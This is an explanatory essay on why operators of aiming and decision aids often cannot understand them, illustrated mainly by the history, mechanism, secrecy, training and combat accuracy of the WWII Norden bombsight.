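# Designing tools their users cannot fully understand: complexity, secrecy and outcomes in automated aiming and decision aids

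## What users of a complex tool do not know, and why

A decision aid is a device or program that gives a person a computed aim, warning, classification or recommendation to act on. Examples include the bombsights of the Second World War, hospital programs that warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and software that proposes targets to military staff. The operator is the person who uses the aid at the moment of action, not its designer, its buyer or the commander. Many operators cannot follow how their aid reaches its output. This inability, whatever its cause, is called opacity. It is often harmless, but in some cases it has contributed to deaths. Whether it does harm depends largely on what the operator does not know.

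Not knowing how a bicycle works is an everyday example of harmless ignorance. For *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Lawson asked people to add the missing frame, pedals and chain to a sketch of a bicycle. Of 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, 44% made at least one mistake that would have stopped the bicycle from working properly. Some ran the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Yet nearly everyone in her studies who seldom or never rode had at some point learned to. Riders can manage without understanding the mechanism because they see and feel at once what the bicycle does when they push a pedal, a check that a gunner lacks while the shell is still in the air.

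### The aiming problem

Gunnery was one of the first fields in which people handed a judgement of this kind to a machine. The target moves while the shell is in flight, so the gunner has to aim at where the target will be. A ship at 30 knots travels 16.89 yards every second, according to *Surface Fire Control Problem*, a chapter of the US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*. In the 20 seconds a shell might be in flight, the ship moves about 340 yards. An aircraft at 200 miles an hour covers more than a mile in the same time.

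The core of the calculation is not difficult. It splits each ship's motion into a part along the line of sight and a part across it. The parts along the line add up to the range rate, the speed at which the distance opens or closes. For example, two ships steaming straight at each other at 30 knots each close at 60. Multiplying the range rate by the shell's time of flight gives the change in range to allow for, and the parts across the line give the sideways correction in a similar way. The aim must also be corrected for wind and for the ship's roll. When the deck leans to one side, it tilts the gun's pivots, so a barrel raised by the correct angle points off to the side and usually drops its shell short. The textbook leaves out the mathematics of the roll correction because it is so complicated.

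Prediction also magnifies small tracking errors. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, the mathematician Wiener (1942) pointed out that an error too small to matter against a target's present position can still spoil the estimate of its future one. Suppose a crew places an aircraft 10 yards behind its true position and then, ten seconds later, 10 yards ahead of it. The speed they compute is 2 yards a second too high. Over a 20-second flight of the shell, that adds 40 yards to the 10-yard error in the last observation, for a total of 50. Wiener counted a burst within about 40 yards of the aircraft as a hit, so this one misses.

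Students of Naval Ordnance and Gunnery learned that working all this out on paper had no practical value in modern gunnery, because it took too many steps and too long. Speed mattered more than saving labour, since the enemy's crew was working on the same problem. The Navy therefore relied mostly on analog computers, which calculate with continuous quantities such as shaft rotations or voltages, whereas digital computers use digits. A slide rule is a simple analog computer. Analog machines suit aiming because the equations stay the same while the speeds and distances in them keep changing, and the answer is ready as soon as the last input goes in. Bombsights used similar technology, according to the encyclopedia article *Detection, Observation, and Fire Control Systems*, and both the army and the navy built directors that tracked aircraft and calculated how far ahead of them anti-aircraft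 guns should aim. At a naval gun, the computed result either appeared on a dial for the crew to match or moved the gun directly.

### Four things an operator may not know

The crew who matched the dial did not need to know how the computer had produced the number. People disagree about how much such users should know about how the tool computes. The Navy expected its students to understand the operating principles completely, but not to master the details of construction. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that soldiers do not need to know why a weapon functions correctly or fails, as long as they can predict when it will do so and act on that knowledge. In his view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or look for the cause of a fault. He compares these soldiers to the handler of a combat assault dog, who has no access to the animal's mind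 but still predicts its behaviour better than an outside animal psychologist would.

Familiarity, however, covers only the situations a user has met, or ones like them. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration, considers unfamiliar ones. It finds that pilots generally manage equipment failures well, but that thin knowledge of the system may leave them less able to respond, especially when no checklist fits the failure. Wood accepts that a learning system will sometimes surprise its handler, and recommends that the two train together for longer. That may well be right for a dog, but he offers the analogy as an argument rather than a measurement, while the working group drew on accident reports and interviews. Some grasp of the principles seems useful for situations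 that rehearsed responses don't cover.

An operator can understand a tool's design fairly well and still lose track of what it is doing now. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected the questions that airline crews ask about their automatic flight systems: what is it doing now, why did it do this, how did I get into this mode? (A mode is a setting that determines which rule the autopilot follows.) They found the potential for such surprises greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot's mental picture of it has gaps, and the feedback about its activity is weak. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then there may be little time left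 to recover.

An operator may also not know *the tool's operating limits or how often it errs*. Operating limits are the conditions under which the tool has been shown to perform as stated. Anti-aircraft predictors of the early 1940s, for example, usually assumed that the aircraft would fly straight. If the pilot turned, a predictor that was working properly still gave a wrong aim, and showed it on the same dials with the same apparent precision as a right one. A crew that knew of the assumption could allow for it without understanding the mechanism. Even within its limits, a tool makes some errors. An operator can rarely work out how often from personal experience, because one person sees few cases and often never learns how they ended.

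Last, an operator may not know that a function exists at all, and so will not ask about it, watch for it or switch it off. This can happen without any concealment. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a certain number of basic modes and left them to learn the rest in regular service. Slides by the firm SA Technologies list "Well I've never seen that before!" among the typical reactions of people who work with automation, and attribute it partly to modes or circumstances that are very rare. Boeing left a flight-control function out of the pilots' manual for the 737 MAX.

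### Complexity, secrecy and short training

People remain ignorant of their tools for three main reasons, and the reasons often occur together.

One reason users do not understand a tool is that its mechanism is too complex. Wood distinguishes two ways this happens with AI. A program may have so many interlocking functions that no person could feasibly work through them, although it would be possible in principle. Or the system may have learned its behaviour from data, in which case even its engineers cannot fully trace how it gets from input to output. Most users of a naval gunnery computer did not understand it, but some engineer could explain every part of it. The designer of a machine-learning system may lack the same knowledge as the operator, in which case a manual cannot supply it.

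Users may also lack information because a state withholds it for security or a company withholds it for commercial reasons. Wartime governments applied this secrecy broadly. Wiener's report described no device in service and its main result was disappointing, yet it carried a warning under the Espionage Act and stayed confidential until 1960. The listed copies went to liaison offices, commands, laboratories and individual scientists. Wood defines opacity by computational complexity alone, which excludes mechanisms that are simple but secret. The distinction hardly matters to an operator who cannot see how the tool works, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because an owner can end secrecy by disclosing the mechanism, which does not make a complex mechanism simpler. An owner can also release test results while keeping the mechanism secret. It is worth checking in each case whether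 owners did so, since operating limits and error rates are usually more useful than a wiring diagram when an operator has to act.

The remaining reason is that someone cut the training to save time or money, even though the information exists and no one is hiding it. "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people," one training manager told Woods and Sarter, who describe strong economic pressure on airlines to shorten courses. When teaching methods improve, companies tend to shorten the course instead of raising proficiency. Woods and Sarter found that new automation creates new things to learn, because the pilot's job shifts towards managing the system and dealing with anomalies, yet buyers seem to expect more automation to reduce spending on human expertise.

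Fifteen years later the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group heard much the same. Aircraft operators balance training time against budget, and required manoeuvres already fill the courses, so little time remains to teach the logic of the flight management system (the computer that holds and follows the planned route). Certain manufacturers supplied no manuals, so some training centres wrote their own and did not revise them as the aircraft changed. But more hours of training alone are not enough, as one operator found to its frustration when it gave its pilots far more than the minimum and they still had difficulty understanding some of the systems. SA Technologies lists poor interface design alongside complexity and insufficient training as a source of poor understanding, and even a well-trained pilot will miss a mode change that the display hides.

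### When to follow the aid

However much operators know about a tool, they must eventually act on its output or set it aside, and either choice can be wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong, against other available evidence. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported a similar tendency among airline pilots, who sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated output that is better than one's own judgement. Psychologists have studied both tendencies in experiments.

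Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which is hard to do. For example, if an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, an operator who always obeys it gets 90 right. A more vigilant operator who corrects 5 of the 10 errors, but also overrules the aid in 8 cases where it was right, gets only 87. To do better than always obeying, the operator needs some way to tell good outputs from bad ones, such as knowledge of the aid's operating limits or an independent source of evidence. If opacity takes away both, telling operators to use their judgement gives them little help.

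### Comparing one tool with another

A bombsight and a hospital alert have little in common as machines. Four questions make them comparable:

- What did the operators know about the tool?
- What did the state or the maker withhold from them, and why?
- How did the operators train?
- What outcome did anyone measure?

The last of these needs the most care, because neither the ingenuity of a device nor its users' confidence in it measures how well it performs. Wiener's statistical predictor, for example, rested on far more powerful mathematics than the methods then in use. But it gave no substantial improvement over them when he tried it on the recorded track of an aircraft, predicting 20 seconds ahead.

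The famous cases are mostly failures, since a failure produces an inquiry and a success usually doesn't, so they cannot show how often opaque tools fail. Large collections of accident reports have the same weakness. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that investigators had identified some gap in the crew's knowledge in over 40% of the accidents it reviewed. This figure would be a much better guide to the danger of such gaps if we also knew how many crews had them and landed safely, but the group noted that very few data sources record pilots who rescue a bad situation.

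Some evidence came from ordinary flights, on which fellow pilots observed the crews at work. Many crews failed to anticipate what the automation would do after a change of mode. The observers regarded this as normal and rarely marked anyone down for it. But a flight was much more likely to stray from its path when the crew both used the automation poorly and lacked knowledge. In the 1990s, Woods and Sarter had similarly found that breakdowns between crew and automation occasionally occurred on regular flights and that most had no significant consequences.

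## How the Norden bombsight worked and what it asked of the bombardier

The Norden bombsight was an analog computer attached to a telescope. American bombardiers, the crew members who aimed the bombs, used it in the Second World War to bomb from level flight at high altitude. Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer, designed it for the US Navy, but the Army Air Forces became its main user. According to Air & Space Magazine, it weighed 50 pounds and had 2,000 parts. It did most of the aiming calculations, but the bombardier still had a great deal to set, read and adjust.

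### When to release the bomb

A bomb starts its fall with the forward speed of the aircraft. Without air, it would keep that speed all the way down, and an aircraft that held its course would be directly overhead when it hit. But drag slows the bomb, so it lands behind the aircraft by a distance called the trail. Drag also makes the fall last a little longer. According to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 2*, the values for trail and time of fall came from proving-ground tests of each type of bomb, and bombardiers looked them up in tables.

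The bomb therefore travels forward by the ground speed times the time of fall, minus the trail. A bombardier cannot measure that distance from the air, but can see an angle. The dropping angle is the angle between straight down and the line to the target at the moment of release. The Army Air Forces Board's *Handbook for Bombardiers* (1944) contains the formula:

tan(dropping angle) = (ground speed × time of fall − trail) / height

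Suppose an aircraft flies 20,000 feet above its target at a ground speed of 300 feet per second, or about 205 miles an hour. Ignoring drag, the bomb takes about 35 seconds to fall, and in that time the aircraft covers 10,500 feet. If the trail is 1,500 feet, the bomb travels 9,000 feet forward. Dividing by the height gives 0.45, the tangent of about 24 degrees, so the bomb has to leave the aircraft when the target is 1.7 miles ahead and about 24 degrees from the vertical.

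Ground speed was the hardest of these quantities to measure. The aircraft's instruments showed its speed through the air, which differs from its speed over the ground because of wind. A ground speed error of 10 miles an hour, or about 15 feet per second, moves the impact by more than 500 feet over a 35-second fall. Bombardiers using the simple sights of the First World War timed the aircraft's progress over the ground with a watch and looked up the settings in tables.

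### How the sight found the angle

Two gyroscopes, heavy, fast-spinning wheels that resist being tilted, kept the sight steady. One kept the sight aligned with the vertical while the aircraft pitched and rolled, and the other, in the base beneath it, kept it pointing in the same direction.

Through a fixed telescope, the ground would appear to slide backwards as the aircraft flew. The Norden cancelled this movement with a motor that slowly turned a mirror (a prism in some accounts), so that the target appeared to stand still. If the mirror turned at the wrong rate, the target crept away from the crosshair, and the bombardier turned a knob until the target stayed still. The mirror's rate then matched the aircraft's actual motion over the ground, including the effect of wind. In this way the bombardier measured the ratio of ground speed to height without reading a number.

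The sight did the multiplication with a spinning disc and a small roller pressed against it. The roller turned faster near the rim of the disc than near the centre. The bombardier first set the disc's speed to represent the time of fall. The Army Air Forces Board gave the rule as 5,300 divided by the time in seconds, or about 151 revolutions a minute for a 35-second fall. The knob then moved the roller in or out, and the roller drove the mirror. When the target appeared to stand still, the roller's speed represented the ground speed. Its distance from the centre therefore represented the ground speed multiplied by the time of fall, the first term in the formula. Subtracting the trail, which the bombardier set with a separate arm, gave the dropping angle. The knob that stopped the target's apparent drift therefore also set the point of release.

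Bombardiers could check this mechanism before take-off. They set the trail to zero and ran the disc at 530 revolutions a minute, the setting for a ten-second fall. The telescope then had to swing from the dropping angle to straight down in ten seconds, give or take a fifth of a second. This had to hold for any dropping angle, because without trail the aircraft always arrives over the target at the same moment as the bomb.

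In a crosswind, the aircraft must point partly into the wind to travel straight. The bombardier used a second control to stop the target's sideways drift, and the sight turned this adjustment into a change of course. The bomb falls behind the aircraft along the line of its heading rather than its path over the ground, so it lands downwind of that path. If the bomb trails by 1,500 feet and the aircraft points 10 degrees off its path, the bomb lands about 260 feet downwind. The sight compensated by guiding the aircraft along a path the same distance upwind of the target. It did not correct for the angle's effect on range, which is only about 23 feet in this example.

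In earlier practice, the pilot flew the corrected course by following a needle on his panel that the bombardier moved. Searle (1989), in *The bombsight war*, describes how each could disrupt the other's work. If the pilot let height or speed vary, he upset the bombardier's tracking, and unsteady tracking made the needle waver, so the pilot flew less accurately. To solve this, Norden linked an autopilot to the sight so that the bombardier could steer the aircraft. Gates reports in *The Norden Bombsight and the U.S. Naval Proving Ground* that the autopilot improved accuracy by 30% in smooth air and 39% in rough air in the Navy's 1935 flight tests.

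During the run, one pointer showed the dropping angle and another showed the sighting angle, which was the current angle of the telescope. The second pointer moved towards the first as the aircraft approached the target. When the pointers met, the sight released the bombs automatically. Automatic release mattered because at 300 feet per second, releasing half a second late moves the impact by 150 feet.

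### What the bombardier still had to do

The vertical gyro was only as accurate as the bombardier's setting of it. To set it, he centred two small bubble levels, like those in a carpenter's level, mounted at right angles to each other. Drapeau, who has written a history of the sight, calls reading them one of the bombardier's most vexing problems, because the aircraft vibrated and moved through rough air. The bubbles also changed size with temperature.

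The Army Air Forces Board counted a displacement of one bubble length as an error of 2 degrees, so half a length is 1 degree. From 20,000 feet, 1 degree covers about 350 feet of ground directly below the aircraft. Along a line of sight 24 degrees forward of vertical, it covers about 420 feet, and the bomb misses by that distance if everything else is right. The Navy's specification for the sight was an average miss of 2.5 feet per 1,000 feet of height, or 50 feet from 20,000. At the 24-degree angle, an error of about one-seventeenth of a bubble length was enough to cause a 50-foot miss.

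Routine levelling was probably much quicker than the eight minutes or more that later accounts often repeat. Searle describes it as taking a significant fraction of the bombing run, and by Drapeau's account a run often lasted less than a minute. Eight minutes may be about right for starting again after the gyro had toppled, which could happen in rough air and make the crew lose the run.

The bombardier also had to work out the aircraft's height above the target and its true airspeed, look up the bomb's time of fall and trail in tables, and enter both in the sight. Most bombardiers also worked out a provisional dropping angle on a hand-held calculator similar to a slide rule, so that they had less to correct on the bombing run. Drapeau counts dozens of preliminary steps. The check sheet used before take-off had 16 items for the sight alone, and the 1944 autopilot needed ten minutes to warm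 up before it could be adjusted. Some of these steps required no theory. To set the autopilot's sensitivity, for example, the crew turned a knob until the aircraft's controls vibrated, then turned it back until the vibration stopped.

Stopping the drift was a good task to give a person because the feedback was immediate. If the ground speed was wrong, the target moved in the crosshairs, and the bombardier could see the correction take effect. But the target could be motionless in the crosshairs and the bomb would still miss if the time of fall or trail was wrong. In the example above, setting the time of fall one second too short would drop the bomb about 300 feet beyond the target.

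Bombardiers could learn little about the cause of a miss from where the bombs fell. The Army Air Forces Board listed ten causes of bombs falling short, including a trail setting that was too small, a bubble displaced to the front, a slipping roller, a telescope cable that was too long and an aircraft that was losing height at release. Some of these are the bombardier's mistakes, others are mechanical faults, and one is a departure from the level flight on which the sight's calculations depended, but they all look the same from the air. Some knowledge of the mechanism helped in finding the cause, since the Board's troubleshooting chart called for testing the parts one at a time.

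Bombardiers also needed to know how the sight worked so that they could get round its limits. Norden had designed it mainly for the Navy's slow flying boats, and the Army's heavy bombers were faster. According to Searle, the range of trail settings was too small for these bombers and the telescope's view did not reach far enough ahead. Army bombardiers could compensate only by entering data they knew to be false, which they could not have done if they had learned only to enter the correct values and trust the result.

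### From the Mark XI to the Mark XV

The wartime sight was easy to use compared with its predecessor, the Mark XI. The Navy ordered three experimental Mark XI sights from Norden in 1922 and tested them two years later at Dahlgren, its proving ground in Virginia, where the bombs fell with "alarming irregularity". After modifications, the crew dropped 18 bombs from 3,000 feet in the final test of 1925. On average they landed 9 feet short and 187 feet to the right, though this doesn't measure scatter, since bombs that fall far short and far over cancel out. According to Gates, the test bombardier was impressed but complained that working the sight took "both hands, both feet, and the teeth". The cockpit was open, and the cold wind made it hard to set the controls precisely.

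To measure ground speed with the Mark XI, the bombardier tracked the target against a timer for about 50 seconds. The Navy bought 80 of the bombsights. The Army tested one in 1931 and found it accurate but "entirely too complicated".

Norden delivered two prototypes of the Mark XV to Dahlgren in February 1931. One still used timing, while the other used the moving mirror described above and could reach a solution in as little as six seconds. The Mark XV was simpler to operate than the Mark XI, and testers scored twice the percentage of hits with it. They also filled 33 pages with deficiencies and suggested corrections. Gates explains that the tests were meant to find faults in a new concept. That October, in a demonstration against the anchored cruiser *Pittsburgh* from 5,000 feet, 50% of the bombs hit with the Mark XV and slightly over 20% with the Mark XI, according to a naval chronology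 published by HistoryCentral.

Figures for the sight's prewar accuracy vary widely, partly because writers often leave out the height. The usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aiming point within which half the bombs fall. From 4,000 feet, the prototype Mark XV achieved a CEP of 35 feet, against 55 for the latest Mark XI. If the error grows in proportion to height, a CEP of 35 feet at 4,000 feet would be 175 feet at 20,000. Writers also cite 75 feet, from 80 runs at some greater height, and 150 feet, for prewar testing in general. They usually don't give an exact height for either, so the figures may not conflict.

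Bergquist (2010), in *Once top-secret WWII bombsights see light of day*, reports that the manufacturer's own tests placed bombs within a 100-foot circle from 20,000 feet under ideal conditions. That is considerably better than the Navy's low-altitude trials would suggest, and it comes from the company that was selling the sight. In a public demonstration at Fort Benning, Georgia, in April 1939, four B-17 bombers hit the outline of a battleship, 600 feet by 105, with ten of their twelve bombs. The outline did not move and nobody was shooting at the aircraft, and crews never matched the results of the trials in combat.

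### Other answers to the same problem

The Sperry Gyroscope Company, where Norden had once worked, tried to eliminate the levelling task. The gyros in its S-1 bombsight spun at 24,000 revolutions a minute, about three times as fast as those in the Norden sight, and a mechanism brought the vertical gyro upright automatically. In a banked turn this mechanism would have settled on a false vertical, so the crew could switch it off and then on again in level flight. Sperry also put the range and course controls on opposite sides of the sight, rather than both on the right as on the Norden, so the bombardier could work them at the same time.

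People still disagree about whether the Norden or the Sperry S-1 was the better sight. Searle argues that the S-1 was much simpler to learn and at least as accurate in the hands of a relatively inexperienced bombardier. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight* calls the S-1 less accurate, and Drapeau thinks it never lived up to its promise. The Norden did better in the Army's tests of 1940 to 1942 on ease of use, maintenance and accuracy, but bombardiers in the field generally reported that the S-1 was more accurate, especially from high altitude. The Army cancelled Sperry's contracts in November 1943, after lobbying by both companies and while the Navy expected a surplus of bombsights.

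Searle's informants included the two engineers who designed the S-1. Neither his account nor the others compare miss distances from the same height. His claim about inexperienced bombardiers is probably the one most worth testing, because a rapidly expanding air force has few experts.

The Royal Air Force found that it could not hit precision targets and turned to bombing whole areas at night (Air Force Magazine, 2008), when a bombardier could not pick out a target far enough ahead to track it with a Norden. A long, straight run also made the bomber easier to shoot down. The computer in the RAF's Mark XIV sight, which reached squadrons in 1942, combined height, airspeed and course from its own instruments with the wind that the bomb aimer entered, so the sight did not have to track the target to measure ground speed. The bomb aimer had only four settings to make. Two of them, the target's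 height above sea level and the bomb's terminal velocity (the speed at which drag stops it accelerating), could be set before take-off, which left wind speed and direction for the flight.

The Mark XIV needed about ten seconds of steady flight before release, so the pilot could weave until shortly before the drop. It also allowed for shallow climbs and dives. However, any error in the wind estimate caused an error in the aim, whereas a Norden bombardier would have seen the target drift and corrected for it. In theory the Mark XIV was less accurate than the Norden, particularly above 20,000 feet. At the usual heights for night bombing, between 12,000 and 16,000 feet, the difference was minor, and in service the two sights performed about equally well.

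The crews who bombed Japan under Lieutenant Colonel Jimmy Doolittle in April 1942 used a far simpler sight, the "Mark Twain", which the engineering website Hackaday describes as 20 cents' worth of machined metal. They did not use the Norden because they had to lighten their B-25 bombers to carry more fuel, it was poorly suited to low altitude, and the Army did not want to risk its capture. The Mark Twain had a flat plate, marked in degrees, that turned left or right to show the pilot the heading. An upright piece on the plate held a sighting bar, notched at the back and pointed at the front like a rifle sight. The bombardier kept the bar on the target, raising its back end as the aircraft approached, and released the bombs when the bar reached the dropping angle for that bomb, height, wind and ground speed.

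Hackaday suggests that the cheap sight may in some cases have worked better than the Norden did in practice, but this is a guess, and the raid did little physical damage from which to judge. Low altitude does favour a simple sight, because errors in ground speed matter less. From 1,500 feet a bomb falls for just under 10 seconds, so an error of 10 miles an hour moves the impact by about 140 feet, compared with more than 500 feet from 20,000 feet.

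## Secrecy, training and combat results of the Norden bombsight

The US military treated the Norden as one of its most important secrets. Ground crews kept the sight covered except when it was in use, armed guards escorted it to and from the aircraft, and it stayed in a vault between flights. According to Drapeau, regulations required crews facing capture to shoot the mechanism, burn it with a device like a blowtorch or throw it overboard. Some bombardiers also swore an oath, though it is unclear how many. Correll (2008), in *Daylight Precision Bombing*, mentions reports that some commanders required one. The wording varied, but every version included a promise to protect the secret with one's life if necessary.

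### What the secrecy cost

The sight needed constant upkeep. Vibration and electrical surges damaged it, its motor brushes shed carbon dust into the bearings, and parts were not always interchangeable between sights. Drapeau writes that the handling rules made efficient maintenance almost impossible. He doesn't measure the effect, but the authorities seem to have seen the same problem, since trouble with field maintenance was one of their reasons for gradually lowering the sight's classification. They put it on public display in November 1944.

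He also reports that in late 1944 up to 75% of some batches of sights failed to meet the specification, missing by 280 feet from 20,000 feet when the limit was 50. Faults in most of a batch are more likely to come from the factory than from the repair shop, which makes secrecy a less likely cause. By then several new manufacturers were making the sight, which required very close tolerances.

Secrecy also kept the Army ignorant of the Navy's work. In January 1928 the head of the Army's air arm asked Brigadier General William Gillmore, whose division bought its equipment, about every bombsight in use there and the Navy's newest design. The Navy had guarded Norden's Mark XI so closely that Gillmore did not know which sight his chief meant. He ordered 25 improved copies of another company's sight and six prototypes of a design that was never fully developed. The delay probably did little harm,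 because the Army found the Mark XI too complicated when it finally tested one.

Supply was a more serious problem. The Army had to buy its sights through the Navy, which controlled all contact with the company and stopped deliveries to the Army in January 1936. In the first year after Pearl Harbor, three-quarters of the 6,900 sights that Norden made went to the Navy, although naval crews had long scored better by dive bombing. *Aviation Ordnance*, a chapter of the Navy's official history, concedes that the Navy had overestimated its needs. The Navy began to cut its orders in mid-1944, and the Army received all but 6,434 of the 43,292 sights produced between July 1939 and September 1945. Rivalry and an exclusive contract explain most of the Army's supply problems better than secrecy does. The main limit on production was a shortage of precision ball bearings.

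Britain repeatedly asked for the sight from 1938, and Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to President Roosevelt about it. The Navy would release the design only if the British could show that its basic concept was already common knowledge. When fairly accurate descriptions appeared in American newspapers and magazines in the winter of 1939, the Navy shut down discussion instead of accepting that the concept was public. The refusal made British officials more reluctant to share their own inventions, such as improvements to sonar. The lack of the sight probably did little harm to British bombing, since the RAF rejected the Norden after receiving some in 1942, largely because it took so long to level.

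### What the secrecy bought

Hermann Lang, a Norden company employee, passed the design to Germany in 1938, before the war began. Drapeau says that he stole the plans and reportedly received $1,500, while other accounts say he redrew them from memory on a visit to Germany. The FBI did not arrest him until June 1941. According to Correll, the Russians stole a sight in 1940, could not work out how to use it and gave it to the Germans, who later recovered many more from wrecked American bombers. In 1944 the United States gave the Soviet Union 100 patrol aircraft with Norden sights and a training package.

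Germany seems to have gained almost nothing from the theft. It already had a bombsight that worked on the same principle, relied mainly on dive bombing, and never used Norden's design. Japan captured several sights and built a simplified version, but found it too complex for mass production. About 20 of a later model were in service when the war ended. The sight was hard to make and use, which protected it at least as well as the guards did. Secrecy may have delayed the Japanese copy, though Japan had little need for high-altitude bombing.

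### Training the bombardiers

Before 1940, bombardiers learned on the job in operational units. The Army then built specialised schools, which began teaching students late in 1941. Air Force Magazine counts more than a dozen of them. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history, the course lasted 12 weeks until mid-1943 and 18 weeks after that. Hardly any applicants wanted to be bombardiers, so at first most students were men who had failed pilot training, and many resented the reassignment.

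The 18-week course had about 425 hours of instruction on the ground and 120 in the air. Students practised first on a steel scaffold, about 12 feet high, that rolled across a hangar floor with a real bombsight on top. Another student steered a small motorised target below. When the sight released its "bomb", a plunger struck a sheet of paper on the target and recorded the error.

In the air, each student first dropped about 100 practice bombs. To qualify, he had to fly at least seven scored missions, three of them at night, with an average miss of no more than 230 feet, adjusted to a bombing height of 12,000 feet. He then dropped about 60 more bombs in conditions closer to combat. The pilot took evasive action until the final approach, which had to be straight and level and last no more than 60 seconds. From 1943, at least 22% of these bombs had to hit. The schools eliminated about 12% of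 students on average, but the rate for a single class ranged from 3.3% to 26.1%, depending partly on how badly the Army needed graduates. The schools produced more than 45,000 bombardiers.

A miss of 230 feet from 12,000 feet is about 19 feet per 1,000 feet of height, nearly eight times the tolerance the Navy specified for the sight. So even in practice bombing, most of the error came from the wind, the bombs, the pilot's flying or the student's settings rather than from imprecision in the instrument.

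Graduates of the early courses knew their equipment poorly and made mistakes in basic computations. The schools had also spent too little time analysing the causes of misses, a serious gap because a wrong setting and a mechanical fault could look the same from the air. The course adopted in June 1943 corrected much of this. Its largest block of ground time went to critiques of practice missions and inspection of the equipment, and it also taught calibration, simple maintenance and the analysis of bombing results. But students still trained in small aircraft that could not fly as high as a heavy bomber and handled differently, so graduates had to adjust their technique when they joined a crew.

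There seems to be no direct evidence that secrecy contributed to these weaknesses. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes them to shortages of qualified instructors, equipment and time, and does not mention secrecy in its account of bombardier training. Students learned the principles of the sight and worked with the real device. In November 1943, headquarters told the Army Air Forces Board to keep coverage of maintenance to a minimum in its planned handbook for bombardiers. But the handbook was still to include whatever simple maintenance a combat bombardier could do in the field, so the order seems meant more to keep the book short than to hide anything. Vaults and guards may have reduced the time available for practice, but this is speculation.

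### Checking the accuracy figures

Bombing in Europe was far less accurate than in training. Correll gives an average circular error of 1,200 feet for 1943 and infers from it that only 16% of bombs landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, but these two figures are inconsistent.

To see why, suppose that the bombs scatter evenly around the aiming point, and that errors in range and errors to the side follow the same bell curve. The CEP, the radius that contains half the bombs, then determines the share that falls within any other radius r:

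share within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

The formula gives 50% when r equals the CEP, as it should, and 94% when r is twice the CEP. For a CEP of 1,200 feet and a radius of 1,000 feet, it gives 38%, more than double the 16% that Correll reports.

Some writers call the 1,200 feet a CEP, which is a median. Correll's wording suggests a mean, which would make the discrepancy slightly larger. For this kind of scatter, the mean miss is about 6% larger than the CEP, so a mean of 1,200 feet corresponds to a CEP of about 1,130 feet and puts 42% of the bombs within 1,000 feet.

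The two accuracy figures don't fit any ordinary pattern of misses, whether or not it follows a bell curve. If half the bombs fell within 1,200 feet of the aiming point and only 16% within 1,000 feet, then 34% fell in the narrow ring between the two circles. The ring has less than half the area of the inner circle, so bombs would have had to land almost five times as densely there as in the inner circle.

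Alternatively, the average may leave out gross errors, such as bombs that fell miles away, while the percentage counts them. Correll doesn't say whether it does, but this alone would reconcile the figures only if analysts had left out about 60% of all bombs, which seems too many. The 1,200 feet may instead describe different missions, or the distance from the aiming point to the centre of each formation's bombs, which ignores how widely they spread. Until someone traces the 1,200-foot figure to its origin, the 16%, which implies a CEP of about 2,000 feet, is safer to use because a count of bombs within a fixed circle does not depend on which kind of average the analyst chose.

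Drapeau's figures have a similar problem. He reports an average error of 1,673 feet for 500-pound bombs dropped in Europe and says that as few as 5% of the Eighth Air Force's bombs fell within 1,000 feet. With that average error, the formula puts about 24% of bombs within 1,000 feet. His 5% is probably the worst result from several studies, none of which he names.

The table converts the shares that Correll reports into CEPs. The last row is for a student who barely met the 230-foot standard, on the assumption that his error would grow in proportion to height.

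| Bombing | Average height (feet) | Share within 1,000 feet | Implied CEP (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth Air Force, 1943 | not given | 16% | 2,000 |
| Eighth Air Force, by 1945 | "much lower" | up to 60% | 870 |
| Eighth Air Force, postwar analysis | 21,000 | 31.8% | 1,350 |
| Fifteenth Air Force, postwar analysis | 20,500 | 30.8% | 1,370 |
| Twentieth Air Force (against Japan), postwar analysis | 16,500 | 31% | 1,370 |
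| Student at the passing standard | 21,000 | 99% | 380 |

In combat in 1943, about five bombs in six fell more than 1,000 feet from the target. If combat had resembled practice, a newly qualified bombardier should have put nearly every bomb within that distance.

### The prewar plan

For their 1941 plan, the Army's planners used results from training and practice to estimate that a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2% chance of hitting a target 100 feet square. Each bomber then has a 98.8% chance of missing. The chance that 220 bombers all miss is 0.988 to the power of 220, or about 7%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 93%. Correll gives 90% for 220 bombers, but 191 would be enough for that.

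If the 1.2% refers to a single bomb, it implies a CEP of about 430 feet, which is close to what students achieved in training. The Army's mistake was applying a practice result to combat. For a small target, the chance of a hit is inversely proportional to the square of the CEP. The same 93% chance would have required about 4,800 bombers instead of 220 at the 2,000 feet implied for 1943, and about 900 at the 870 feet implied for 1945.

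The calculation also assumes that each bomber aims independently, so that one crew's mistake is unrelated to the next crew's. The Army soon stopped having each bomber aim independently.

### One bombardier for the whole formation

Colonel Curtis LeMay, who commanded a bomber group in England, put his best bombardiers in the leading aircraft, and the other crews dropped their bombs when they saw the leader's fall. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that analysts who studied photographs taken after raids also concluded that accuracy would be much better if a whole group released with its leader than if every bombardier chose his own moment. Their conclusion contradicted both official procedure and popular belief.

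The practice gave the hardest task to the people who did it best, and it stopped neighbouring aircraft from drifting towards each other as their separate bombsights steered them at the same target. It also meant many of the men who had spent months learning the Norden no longer aimed with it in combat.

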